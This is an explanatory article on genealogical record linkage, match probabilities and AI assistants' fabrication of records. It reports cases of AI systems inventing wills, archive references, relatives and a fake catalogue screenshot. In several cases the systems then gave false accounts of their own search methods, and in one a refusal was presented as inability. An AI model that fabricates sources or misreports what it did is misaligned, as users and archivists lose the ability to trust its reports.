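# How AI research assistants should report uncertain record linkage instead of fabricating lineages

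## What does it mean to link records, and what counts as inventing a lineage?

Record linkage is the task of deciding whether two or more records describe the same person. The American statistician Halbert Dunn named it in a 1946 paper. "Each person in the world creates a Book of Life", he wrote, and he described record linkage as assembling its pages. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review of the field, treat Dunn's paper as the first on the subject. Dunn expected birth certificate numbers to connect each person's records, but historians seldom have such numbers. Digital Panopticon's *Record linkage*, a guide from a project that traces people tried at London's Old Bailey court, lists the usual obstacles as varied spellings, imprecise dates and the lack of a unique identifier.

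A lineage is a chain of parents and children that genealogists build by linking records. Some genealogists now consult AI assistants, which are chat programs that run on large language models (systems that generate text by predicting what is likely to come next). These assistants can transcribe old handwriting, search catalogues and compare entries, but they have also supplied relatives, records and archive references that do not exist.

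Family historians and social scientists rely on lineages. *EnsembleLink* (2026), a paper on linkage software, describes record linkage as "fundamental" to social scientists' empirical work. Heirs need lineages to claim estates, and applicants for citizenship by descent need them to claim passports. Percival (2026) reported in *Americans face major delays in claiming Canadian citizenship* that 139,200 people were waiting for decisions on citizenship certificates after Canada widened its descent rules.

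### Three kinds of claim in one small tree

Take an imaginary weaver, Thomas Garside, and three records:

- a baptism register, with an entry in March 1819 for Thomas, son of Robert and Ann Garside;
- the 1851 census, with a Thomas Garside, weaver, aged 32, born in the same parish and living with his wife Mary and a son James, aged 5;
- a will from 1874, in which a Thomas Garside leaves his house to "my son James".

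Most people would draw a family tree from these documents without much thought, going from Robert and Ann to Thomas (1819–1874) to James. Much of that tree appears in none of the documents, though it looks like a summary of them.

An *identity claim* is a statement that two records describe one person. The tree is correct only if the baby in the register is the weaver in the census, and the weaver is the man who made the will. It can give James both an age and a house only if the two Jameses are also one person. A researcher has to infer this from names, ages and places, and names are weak evidence. Dutch Genealogy's *Identity is more than a name* points out that records with the same name may belong to different people, and that one person may be recorded under different names. For instance, some Dutch families took their name from their farm and changed it when they moved.

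Genealogists therefore look at much more than the name. *Proving Identity* (2014), from Evidence Explained, a website on the analysis of historical sources, defines identity as the combination of a person's life course, relationships and origin, and asks researchers to distinguish the person from everyone else of the same name in that place and time. Family Tree Magazine's *6 Tips for Proving Your Ancestor’s Identity (+ Common Errors)* includes occupation, religion, landownership, literacy and handwriting among its markers. If the weaver marked his marriage entry with a cross but the will has a practised signature, the link between the two records looks weaker.

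A *kinship claim* is a statement that one person was the parent, child, spouse or other relative of another. The register is direct evidence that Robert and Ann were the parents of the boy whose baptism it records. But the claim that Robert was the grandfather of the James who got the house holds only if the identity claims connecting the two men are true.

The evidence may not even settle whether two records describe one person or two relatives. Binette and Steorts give an example from a United Nations list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war. One entry is for Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and another is for "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date of death and municipality. These could be two reports of one man, or reports of a father and son who died on the same day. Binette and Steorts write that in many such cases, the best anyone can do is estimate a probability.

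A *provenance claim* states where a piece of information comes from, for example that the will is in a particular archive under a particular reference and contains the words "my son James". Evidence Explained's *The Academic's QuickGuide to Family History* (2014) makes careful documentation of each assertion's source one of five conditions for believing any claim about kinship or identity. Anyone with access to the archive can check a provenance claim by opening the file, which isn't true of the other two kinds of claim. The weaver's identity, for example, may always remain uncertain.

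All three kinds of claim depend on someone reading the record correctly. If a transcriber misreads the weaver's age as 52, the weaver no longer fits the baptism. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes an assistant for exploring civil rights archives, reports pilot tests of AI transcription on handwritten documents. The transcripts were often fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places, which are the words a genealogist most needs.

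A name that was never on the page is worse than a misread one. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, found that AI models which take images as input added people to lists of names. They also filled unreadable patches with plausible words, even when explicitly told to mark such text as illegible. Different models produced different words for the same patch, which suggests that the words came from language patterns the models had learned rather than the writing on the page.

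A lower error rate does not remove the problem. For *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), specialists in old handwriting compared a transcription model's output with a version corrected by Google's Gemini model. In one 161-word passage, the corrections cut the errors from 24 to 10. The specialists still warned that the corrected text might mislead researchers where the rougher one would not. The most dangerous errors are those without a misspelled or incomprehensible word to put the reader on guard.

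### A false link and a fabrication

Suppose that Robert's brother also had a son called Thomas, whom the same clergyman baptised a year later, and that the weaver was this cousin. The tree then contains a *false link*, which treats records of two different people as records of one. Every document is real, every transcription may be right, and the reasoning was fairly sensible, but James has the wrong grandparents, and all of Ann's ancestors are wrong too. Robert's parents do belong in the tree, but only because the weaver's real father happened to be Robert's brother.

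The opposite error is a *missed link*, in which two records of one person are not joined, perhaps because a clerk wrote "Gartside". *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron), guidance on the British government's website, explains how both errors arise. False links occur when different people share the same identifying details, or when those details do not distinguish people well enough. Missed links occur when details are recorded wrongly, change during a person's life or are missing. A false link can merge two people into one, and a missed link can split one person into two. *Reflections on modern methods* (Doidge and Harron, 2019) illustrates this with two hospital admissions, which appear as one patient admitted twice if the records are linked and as two patients admitted once each if they are not.

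When it is uncertain whether two records match, reducing false links generally means missing more true ones, and vice versa. Doidge and colleagues would accept some false links when tracing people exposed to an infection, since later inspection can remove them, but would avoid them when contacting people about a sensitive health condition. A lineage is closer to the second case, because a false link adds a whole line of someone else's ancestors, whereas a missed link leaves a gap that a later researcher may fill.

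A *fabrication* is a record, reference, person or relationship that the assistant presents as found although no source it consulted contains it. An assistant would be fabricating if, when asked for Thomas's marriage, it gave a date in June 1843, a bride called Mary Holt and a register reference without having opened any register. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* reports that Gemini gave four archive references for one man's will, all of which belonged to other men's wills. American Ancestors' *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogical Research* describes an assistant that pointed to the right place for a record and then made up the record.

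The word "fabrication" implies nothing about intent here. The test is whether a source that the assistant consulted contains the thing it reports, and this test settles some awkward cases:

- If Thomas really did marry a Mary Holt, the marriage entry is still a fabrication, because the assistant had no source for it.
- A genuine archive reference with invented contents attached to it is a fabrication too, and so is an extra name in the transcript of a genuine list.
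- "Robert was probably his father, judging by the ages and the parish" is an inference, and may be a good one. "The will names Robert as his father", when it does not, is a fabrication.

The two failures need different remedies. A false link calls for more evidence and a more honest statement of what that evidence supports. A researcher who doubts the link between the baptism and the census can look for the cousin's burial or marriage, and lower the stated probability in the meantime. Someone who disagrees can reassess the same documents.

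A fabricated record provides no evidence to weigh, so calling the 1843 marriage "60% likely" would only make it seem more credible. It helps to check that the record exists and contains what the assistant reported, and to stop the assistant from presenting records it never retrieved. Such a check would not catch the mistaken link to the cousin, because the cousin's baptism entry is real.

General caution about weak matches does not catch fabrications, and may favour them. Linkage methods give higher scores to records that agree. When a language model invents an entry, it draws partly on the details in the user's question, so the entry will tend to agree with everything the user already has. A real marriage entry with a misspelled surname and an age that is off by two years could easily score lower.

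### Match probability, calibration and abstention

The *match probability* is the probability, given the evidence compared, that two records describe the same person. It can change with new evidence. For Thomas's baptism and the census, it might be 80% at first and fall towards 50% once the cousin turns up. The standard formula comes from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, and Germany's federal statistical office still uses software based on it, according to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026). Fellegi and Sunter also allowed for uncertain cases by classing each pair of records as a link, a possible link or no link.

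A stated probability is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often such claims turn out to be true. If an assistant attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred identity claims, about eighty should be true. If only fifty are, the assistant is overconfident, however carefully it words the claims.

*Abstention* means declining to assert an answer because the evidence does not settle the question. The simplest form is "I don't know." The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also count as abstention any answer that points out a problem in the question. For example, a good assistant asked which ship Thomas emigrated on might reply that nothing in the records shows he emigrated.

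A system that uses its own confidence to decide when to answer will decide badly if that confidence is poorly calibrated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, relies on its confidence in this way, and found similar patterns in the other models it tested. GPT-4o's decisions to abstain followed its confidence more closely than the difficulty of the question. It abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and the chance of abstaining fell by roughly twelve percentage points for each ten-point rise in confidence. A model that behaves this way and is overconfident in matches based on a common surname would answer when it should abstain.

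The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over claims. Lower scores are better. A claim given an 80% probability scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false.

The squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose that eighty out of a hundred links are true. An assistant that gives every link 80% averages 0.16. One that proposes the same links but gives each 100% averages 0.20, which is worse, because it was certain about the twenty false links.

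### Answering from memory and answering from sources

A language model can produce a detail about Thomas in three ways. It can generate the detail from memory, meaning the patterns that training left in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. It can take the detail from documents the user supplies, such as a photograph of the will. Or it can run a live search, in which software fetches web pages or catalogue entries and adds them to the model's input before it answers. One reply may mix all three, and every detail is written in the same confident prose regardless of its source.

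The difference matters a great deal for an obscure ancestor. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that a model's memory is adequate for popular subjects but fails for rare ones. A weaver who appears only three times in the archives is a very rare subject, so whatever a model generates about him from memory is likely to be a guess based on what weavers' records usually look like.

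A citation tells the reader where to look, but it doesn't reliably show where a model got its answer. Abbas and colleagues tested this by giving models a question with retrieved passages, then replacing a value in those passages (usually a date) with a false one and asking again. If a model then reported the false value, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, compared with 93% to 98% of the claims from the passages.

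The exact rates deserve little weight, because they rose when the researchers moved the dates further from the truth and because the largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The finding about citations is harder to set aside, because the models attached them almost as readily in both cases. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at telling the two cases apart. A person who opened the cited passage would have done better in this experiment, since the edited text no longer contained the date. In ordinary use, the passage is unedited and may well agree with what the model produced from memory. Even a careful reader then cannot tell whether the model used the passage, unless the assistant's software records what it retrieved and shows it.

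## How do AI assistants invent records and relatives?

Lyn James, a family historian, has given one of the fullest accounts of an assistant inventing a genealogical record. She uses the free version of Gemini on most days that she does research, and she shared her chats with *Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine*, which published the story in 2026.

### The will of Francis Beaton

James was tracing Richard Beaton, whose will went through the Prerogative Court of Canterbury in 1590. This church court handled the wills of wealthy people and people with property in more than one diocese. Gemini's answer listed two more wills in the court's indexes, Thomas Beaton's from 1639 and Francis Beaton's from 1652, and placed all three men in Over Compton, Dorset.

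Richard's and Thomas's wills were real. James found both in Discovery, the online catalogue of Britain's National Archives, but found nothing for Francis. She had some reason to keep looking, because Richard's will mentioned a son called Francis, who could have lived until 1652. But she had used Gemini to transcribe that will, so the evidence that made Gemini's claim plausible also came from Gemini.

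She then asked Gemini to help her find Francis's will. It gave her four references, all within PROB 11/221, a part of the National Archives' collection of the court's wills. Each looked right but belonged to another man. PROB 11/221/421, for example, is the will of Lazarus Swett. Gemini also supplied "quire" numbers (a quire is a gathering of folded sheets in a bound volume), which someone would normally get from the register itself or a good index to it.

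James next asked how Gemini had found the record, and requested an image of its search result. Gemini sent what looked like a screenshot of the National Archives' website, showing a fifth reference, which was also wrong. The logo was incorrect and the word "Archives" had an extra letter. Her request to "create" an image file may have contributed, but the picture showed a catalogue search result that did not exist.

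When she questioned the image, Gemini said that an AI tool had generated it and that Gemini had no live connection to the catalogue. It then listed what it had supposedly done: guessed numbers that looked plausible for that part of the register, added the quires to make them sound researched, and "reconstructed" a method to justify its earlier answers.

The confession is generated text, like the references, and does not establish what happened inside the model, though its unflattering detail makes it easy to believe. James's catalogue searches show that the references were wrong, and the misspelled website shows that the screenshot was fake, but nothing outside the conversation supports Gemini's explanation for adding the quires. The confession also contains a new unsupported claim, that PROB 11/221 has no will for a Francis Beaton "of Mudford". If Gemini really had no access to the catalogue,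 it could not have checked this, and its earlier answer had placed him in Over Compton.

In *The Presence of Absence*, an essay for the Royal Historical Society, Waddington (2026) gives another example of an assistant explaining itself badly. ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier in 1940 but drew one for 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. When asked why, it said that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. Waddington concludes that a system's explanation of a failure is no more reliable than the rest of its output. A log of the searches the software ran would be much better evidence.

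The magazine also ran its own test, asking Gemini for all the court's seventeenth-century records of Dorset men called Beaton. Gemini listed five wills, but the references belonged to people with other surnames. The list omitted both the genuine will from 1639 and Francis. One retest proves little, but it suggests that Gemini had not memorised an index entry for Francis and then garbled the number. Both times, Gemini gave well-formed references that belonged to the wrong wills.

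### Requests for records that archives cannot find

In the summer of 2025, a patron asked American Ancestors, a genealogical society in Boston, to find the marriage record of a couple from the late 1700s. ChatGPT had supplied the date and three sensible places to look: the society's own website, the genealogy website FamilySearch and the Massachusetts State Archives. Staff searched the databases and then checked the exact pages ChatGPT had specified, but they did not find the marriage.

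This shows that ChatGPT's description of those pages was false, though the couple may still have married, since the record could be lost or somewhere else. A vaguer answer, such as "the marriage probably took place in Boston", would have been much harder to refute.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives cover wars and humanitarian work, has received similar requests. Its *Important notice* warned that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. In December 2025, Vergano reported in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that one of these platforms was the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". The notice also asked researchers not to assume that the ICRC was withholding a document merely because nobody could find it. Invented references can therefore make researchers suspicious of an archive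 as well as create extra work for its staff.

Sarah Falls, who runs researcher services at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that the library estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of its emailed reference questions. Only some of these contain invented citations, so the figure is not an error rate. In a 2026 post, the library reported that it was receiving more questions apparently written with AI, but thought outright falsehoods might be less common than in the early days of chatbots. Both could be true if many more people are using the tools.

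Falls said it is much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist. A librarian can check an invented journal article against the journal's list of contents, but a letter or parish list may have only one copy, which could be uncatalogued or in the wrong box. A librarian named Marcyk told the Michigan broadcaster WKAR (2026) that before ChatGPT, a citation someone sent in could be hard to obtain but was fairly certain to exist. Falls expected her library to limit the time staff spend on such checks. Researchers with a genuine but obscure reference may also get less help.

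McQuirter (2026), in *AI for Archival Research?*, writes that chatbots have also benefited the Hagley Museum and Library by bringing its collections to the attention of researchers who might never have noticed them. The chatbots also list items that do not exist, along with new material that the library owns but has not yet processed. An archive's failure to produce an item therefore does not prove that a chatbot invented it.

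### True and false leads

Waddington got a similar mix of good and bad leads when she asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. ChatGPT named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author, but Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. In the same session it pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and she found the entry when she checked. In a later session ChatGPT said Goebbels had never mentioned the book, and in a third it recommended a "scholarly" resource that was a neo-Nazi edition.

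All four answers sounded equally confident, and Waddington caught the errors only because she already knew the subject. A beginner who asked again would have noticed that the two answers about Goebbels contradict each other, but would not have known which to believe, and the later answer was false.

In 2026 the historian Jordan Sand asked three AI assistants about a diary that no chatbot was likely to have seen. Sand (2026) explains in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* that a Japanese schoolgirl, whom he calls Setsuko S., kept the diary during the Second World War. Her family printed it privately in 2019, and it is not online. Sand asked the assistants what she had written about Saipan, the Pacific island where American and Japanese forces fought in 1944.

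ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. Gemini Pro described Setsuko as a typist on Saipan whose diary opened with the words "Now begins our cave life." Sand traced that phrase to the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular accounts of the battle often quote. Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside throughout and never visited the island. When Sand asked for sources, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro both added invented details. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no widely known or verifiable source for such a diary.

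Sand's explanation is that a chatbot falls back on whatever most sources describe. English-language writing that connects Saipan with Japan is mostly about the battle, so Gemini put the diarist in it. This explanation fits the case well, but three answers are too few to confirm it. In family history, a chatbot might likewise give an obscure emigrant the port, ship and motive of better-known emigrants from the same region.

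### Invented husbands and wives

Assistants have also invented relatives for living people. In *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*, Al-Sibai describes asking several chatbots that question. She was unmarried, but Gemini named Ahmad Durak Sibai as her husband. The only person she could find with that name was a Syrian painter, born in 1935, who appeared to have died in the 1980s. ChatGPT listed a friend's spouse as "Levon Honkers", a joke from the friend's own social media profile. Two of her colleagues, each married to someone else, were identified as a couple.

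In several of these answers, a resemblance or a nearby name seems to have replaced evidence. Al-Sibai's supposed husband nearly shared her surname, and another colleague's supposed spouse was an Austrian composer with the same surname as his. A genealogist who did this would be claiming kinship from a name alone. Newer models have replaced the ones she tested, so her results don't show how current assistants answer.

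An invented claim can do more damage when it comes with correct family details. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) reports that ChatGPT gave a Norwegian man's home town and number of sons correctly, then falsely added that he had murdered two of them. He could deny the claim, but nobody is alive to deny an invented marriage for a weaver who died in 1874, and the weaver's descendants may welcome it because it fills a gap.

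### Five kinds of fabrication

The cases contain five kinds of fabrication, and a single answer may combine several of them.

| Kind | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Francis Beaton's will of 1652 | Look for a record of the event or relationship |
| False precision | The quire numbers | Find the exact detail in the source |
| Invented source | A repository that never existed, or a reference that leads to another man's will | Open the reference |
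| Invented method | The screenshot of a catalogue search | Compare it with the software's log of searches |
| Real facts attached to the wrong person | A soldier's words in a schoolgirl's diary | Search for the detail without the person's name |

An AI assistant can invent precise details even when the source is genuine. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to summarise a paper he had co-written on poetry workshops. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth remarks that a number like this makes a sentence feel checked. An exact baptism date has the same effect in a family tree, and a reader who confirms only that the register exists will not notice if the date is invented.

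Fabrication can resemble a false link when it attaches real facts to the wrong person. An assistant that mistakes the cousin's baptism for Thomas Garside's has made a false link. If it instead reports that Thomas's own entry contains the cousin's birthday, it has fabricated the contents of a record.

Some other classifications cover only the content of an answer. The AI Hallucinations Project's *Final White Paper*, by a team at the City University of New York, describes more than 140 errors that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude made about Black American and Puerto Rican history. Its categories include "Invented Figure", "Misattribution" and "Temporal Error". Genealogists need separate categories for sources and methods, because readers rely on sources and methods to check everything else.

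### Forged pedigrees before AI

People were mixing real records with invented ones long before chatbots. Gustave Anjou, a convicted forger from Sweden, moved to New York in 1890 and sold pedigrees to wealthy American families for about $9,000 each. Digging History's *Being Aware of Past Incidences of Genealogical Fraud* (2026) summarises what the genealogist Robert Charles Anderson found in them. Most of the citations were to real documents that contained what Anjou claimed, but the family connections depended on occasional invented documents, which had no citations. A client who spot-checked the citations would have found nothing wrong. NGS Monthly's *Genealogical Fraud* dates the full exposure in print to 1991, long after Anjou's death in 1942. Forgeries have also got into official collections. American Ancestors' *man of information* (2017) describes a forger called Davies who obtained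 copies of his own forged wills from registries. According to American Ancestors' *Mayflower hoaxes* (2020), false ancestries of the *Mayflower* passengers, including one that Anjou invented, keep reappearing in online trees although genealogists have refuted them in print. Twenty trees that agree may all derive from one forged document, and a record invented by an assistant can spread in the same way once somebody adds it to a tree.

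### How common are such inventions?

Case reports show that an assistant can invent a record, but not how often it happens. James had a story to tell because Gemini failed, and a researcher who got a correct reference would have had little reason to contact a magazine. Archives also see a skewed sample, because people with a false reference often need help, while those who find the right will in the catalogue may never email a librarian. The New York project collected errors, so its total cannot show what share of answers were wrong either.

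The reports are also biased in the other direction, because people report only the inventions they notice. Waddington caught hers because of her expertise, and Illingworth caught his because he had co-written the paper. An invented great-grandmother who fits into a tree may never be noticed. Measuring the rate of invention would require asking a fixed set of questions with known answers, including some for which no record exists, and counting every reply.

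### Can an assistant report that it found nothing?

The ICRC notice states that generative AI tools always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists", which is false if taken literally. DeepSeek gave Sand a no-information answer in 2026, and Claude generally declined to name spouses for Al-Sibai. GPT-4o also abstained on some questions in the tests described earlier. Gemini stated that Francis Beaton's will did not exist, but only after James had challenged it repeatedly.

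The evidence better supports a weaker warning, that an assistant may invent an answer when it should abstain and that users cannot rely on it to abstain. In 2026, two of the three assistants Sand tested invented answers when they should have abstained. He ran only one test and hesitated to generalize from it, so it is weak evidence of which assistant is safest.

A statement that no record exists can also be wrong. DeepSeek's answer was accurate because it referred to widely known and verifiable sources. If it had answered that Setsuko never kept a diary, it would have been wrong, because her family's edition exists but DeepSeek couldn't access it. Assistants can also misstate why they don't answer. Waddington gave one platform a link to a document that has been widely used in undergraduate teaching for decades, and it replied that it lacked the capacity to help. She regards this as unwillingness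 to discuss the subject, presented as inability.

The user therefore needs to know whether the assistant searched, and where. An accurate first answer to James would have been that Gemini had not searched the National Archives' catalogue and had no information on whether Francis Beaton left a will.

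## How is the probability that two records describe one person worked out?

The standard way to judge whether two records describe one person is to compare them field by field (surname, age, birthplace and so on). For each field, the researcher works out how likely the match or mismatch would be if the records described one person, compared with how likely it would be if they described two.

The approach began in medical research. In 1959, Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues described in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* how they used a computer to match 34,138 births in British Columbia to a file of 114,471 marriages, so that they could study hereditary disease in families. They gave more weight to agreement on rare details. If both records say that the husband was born in Switzerland and the wife in New Zealand, that is strong evidence that they describe the same couple. Agreement that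 both spouses were born in British Columbia is weak evidence, because it fits so many couples.

Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, turned this approach into the general theory behind the standard formula.

### Match weights and three outcomes

The Fellegi–Sunter model uses two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the two records describe the same person. It is below 1 because clerks misspell names and people misremember their ages.
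- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records describe different people. For a particular surname, it is roughly the share of the population with that name.

When a field agrees, the strength of the evidence is m/u. If the surname agrees in 90% of true matches (m) and 1% of other pairs (u), agreement is 90 times as likely for a match as for a non-match. When a field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u), here 0.1/0.99 or about 0.1, which counts against a match. A blank field has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability.

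If the fields are independent, the ratios multiply. Software usually adds their logarithms instead, and the sum is the *match weight*. With base-2 logarithms, which Newcombe and colleagues used, each extra point doubles the ratio, and ten points multiply it by about a thousand.

A researcher has found Thomas Hale, another imaginary man, in the 1860 census and is looking for him among 10,000 men in the 1870 census. Age "agrees" if a man in the 1870 census is about ten years older than Hale was in 1860.

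| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Forename | 0.9 | 0.03 | 30 | +4.9 | −3.3 |
| Age | 0.85 | 0.1 | 8.5 | +3.1 | −2.6 |
| Birthplace | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 | +2.2 | −4.0 |

A man who agrees on all four fields has a match weight of 16.7.

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Pairs that score above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and pairs in between are possible links. Suppose the thresholds are 15 and 8. The man whose record agrees on everything is a link. A man whose record agrees on everything except birthplace scores 6.5 + 4.9 + 3.1 − 4.0 = 10.5, which makes him a possible link. One who shares only Thomas's name scores 4.8 and is a non-link.

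An assistant that calls a man a possible match is using the method as Fellegi and Sunter designed it, since their theory included this middle outcome from the start. The user chooses what share of non-matching pairs the rule may wrongly link and what share of matching pairs it may wrongly reject. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, within those limits, their rule leaves as few pairs undecided as possible. But they did not want many undecided pairs, because somebody has to examine them by hand, and they thought a process that produced many of them "of doubtful utility".

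### Where m and u come from

A researcher can estimate u from how common each name or birthplace is, and m from how often clerks make mistakes. A researcher can also match some records by hand and count the agreements. *Probabilistic Record Linkage for Genealogical Research*, a study from Brigham Young University, did this with 9,279 records from two counties in North Carolina, many of them from Quaker meetings. The researchers found 880 people with more than one record and calculated the weights from those people's records.

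Their weights show why agreement and disagreement need separate numbers. Agreement on sex added only 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, since two random people share a sex about half the time), but disagreement subtracted 8.16. Agreement on birth year added 4.61, while disagreement subtracted only 1.09 because records of one person often give different years.

When nobody has matched any records by hand, software can estimate m and u from the two files alone. It looks for two groups of pairs, one that mostly agrees and one that mostly doesn't, and treats them as matches and non-matches. Farley and Gutman (2020) point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* that this procedure always finds two groups, even if the files have nobody in common.

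### A match probability for Thomas Hale

A match weight measures how far the evidence should move an estimate, but the estimate also needs a starting value. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the widely available linkage program Splink, therefore lists a third quantity alongside m and u. This is the *prior*, the probability of a match before anyone compares the records.

Thomas might have died, emigrated or been missed by the census-taker, so suppose there is a 0.7 chance that he is among the 10,000 men. Before the comparison, each man has an equal share of that 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the chance that Thomas isn't among them.

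One man agrees on all four fields. Multiplying the ratios gives:

90 × 30 × 8.5 × 4.75 = 109,012.5

Multiplying this by the man's share of the prior gives his relative weight, w:

w = 0.7 × 109,012.5 / 10,000 = 7.63

If every other man's weight is small enough to ignore, only two possibilities remain, and the match probability is:

7.63 / (7.63 + 0.3) = 0.96

Now suppose that the researcher finds a second man who agrees equally well. Each man's probability becomes:

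7.63 / (7.63 + 7.63 + 0.3) = 0.49

The remaining 0.02 (0.3 divided by 15.56) is the probability that neither man is Thomas. The first man's record and his match weight of 16.7 haven't changed, but his match probability has halved. A researcher who stops at the first good candidate can't know which of these two situations applies.

Agreement on a rarer surname is much stronger evidence of a match. If only 0.2% of men share the surname, u falls from 0.01 to 0.002 and the surname's ratio rises from 90 to 450. Then w becomes 38.15, and the probability for a lone candidate is 38.15 / (38.15 + 0.3) = 0.99.

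Ignoring the other 9,999 men makes these figures slightly too high. The real Thomas may be in the 1870 census with a misspelled surname or a wrong age, while a stranger happens to agree on everything. Allowing for that would lower the 0.96 to about 0.93 on average. The correction is small here, but it would matter more with worse records.

### Fields that repeat the same evidence

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the fields are independent, both among matches and among non-matches. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives city and postcode as an example of dependent fields. Two people with the same postcode almost always live in the same city, so using both fields counts the same evidence twice.

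Surnames and birthplaces often go together in the same way. Suppose the Hales are a local family, and 60% of the other men called Hale were born in Thomas's county, compared with 20% of men in general. Agreement on birthplace then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, instead of 4.75. The lone candidate's probability falls from 0.96 to 0.89.

Brothers are a harder case because they share all four parental names, so these are not four separate pieces of evidence that two records describe one person. By the weights in the North Carolina study, two records that agree on both parents' forenames and surnames gain 11.87 points. Different given names subtract only 2.81, leaving 9.06. This is above the study's upper threshold of 7.88, so two brothers could be linked as one person. If both records also have full birth dates that differ in day, month and year, the score falls to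 4.88. This is still above the lower threshold of 4.40, so the brothers remain a possible link.

Fellegi and Sunter knew that dependence between fields could make the weights lose their meaning as probabilities, but they expected the links to remain fairly reliable if the files contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe later research that broadly agrees. Allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, and made little difference when they were good at it. Old records often contain little more than a common name, an approximate age and a county.

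An extra field is most useful when it adds new information. Newcombe and colleagues found that a bride usually shared her surname with many other brides, but nearly 80% of the pairs of husband's and wife's surnames occurred only once in their marriage file (after coding the names by sound). Different couples can still share both surnames, and they mention two brothers who married two sisters.

### Priors and the size of the search

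The 0.7 in Thomas's calculation has to be estimated from evidence such as death rates, migration figures or the known gaps in a census. If the right figure is 0.3, perhaps because most young men left the district in the 1860s, the lone candidate's probability is 0.82.

The probability also falls as the number of people searched grows, because a larger file contains more strangers who could agree by chance. By the same formula, a lone candidate among 100,000 men gets 0.72. Newcombe and colleagues likewise expected false links to rise in proportion to the size of the marriage file. They suggested adding full forenames, the couple's cities of birth and the date of the marriage before trying the method on a larger population.

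Fellegi and Sunter's theorem doesn't include the prior, so its error levels are easy to misread. They limit the share of *non-matching pairs* that the rule links, but a user usually wants to know the share of *links* that are wrong, which can be far higher.

In the North Carolina study, the linkage rule with one set of thresholds linked only 1.87% of non-matching pairs, yet most of its links would have been wrong. The study had 218,813 non-matching pairs and only 2,118 matching ones. By these figures, the rule would have made about 4,100 false links and about 1,700 true ones.

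Binette and Steorts add that the error rates people set in the Fellegi–Sunter framework don't hold in practice, because the assumptions behind them fail. For the 1990 United States census, staff instead chose thresholds by looking through lists of candidate pairs.

### Search filters that lose the right person

Comparing every record with every other becomes impractical as files grow. Fellegi and Sunter noted that two files of 100,000 records each would need ten billion comparisons. Researchers therefore compare only records that share a detail such as a surname or district, and treat all other pairs as non-links without examining them. This practice, called *blocking*, reduces false links but increases missed ones.

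In Thomas's case, the surname disagrees in one out of ten true matches. A search that requires the exact surname would exclude those matches before the comparison began, and no later calculation could recover them. The researcher might then find a stranger called Thomas Hale, see no other candidate and give him a match probability of 0.96.

Searching by sound is safer. Newcombe and colleagues used Soundex, a code made of a name's first letter and three digits, which gives Hale, Hail and Hall the same code. In their records, spelling differences affected 4.4% of couples' surnames but changed the codes of only 1.6%. Soundex still depends on the first letter, so it would miss Thomas if a clerk had dropped the H and written "Ale".

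Some collections have no reliable field to filter on. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, linked Californian voter lists from 1932 and 1936, each with more than 260,000 entries. The names contained many mistakes because software had read them from scanned pages. The researchers first made a quick, broad comparison to find the groups of records where the right match was in doubt, then ran slower calculations only on those groups.

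An AI assistant that reads only the first page of search results is also filtering the records, often by unknown rules. Its "only candidate" may be the only man whose name the website's search matched. A match probability calculated from those results would need a lower prior, because the search may have missed Thomas.

McVeigh and colleagues also chose not to use voters' party in matching, although their lists recorded it and it could have helped. They wanted to learn how often people changed party, and counting agreement on party as evidence would have made the links favour people who hadn't changed. Family historians face the same problem. A researcher who chooses one Thomas because he lived next door to the supposed father can't then use Thomas's address as fresh evidence that the man was his father.

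### Links decided one pair at a time

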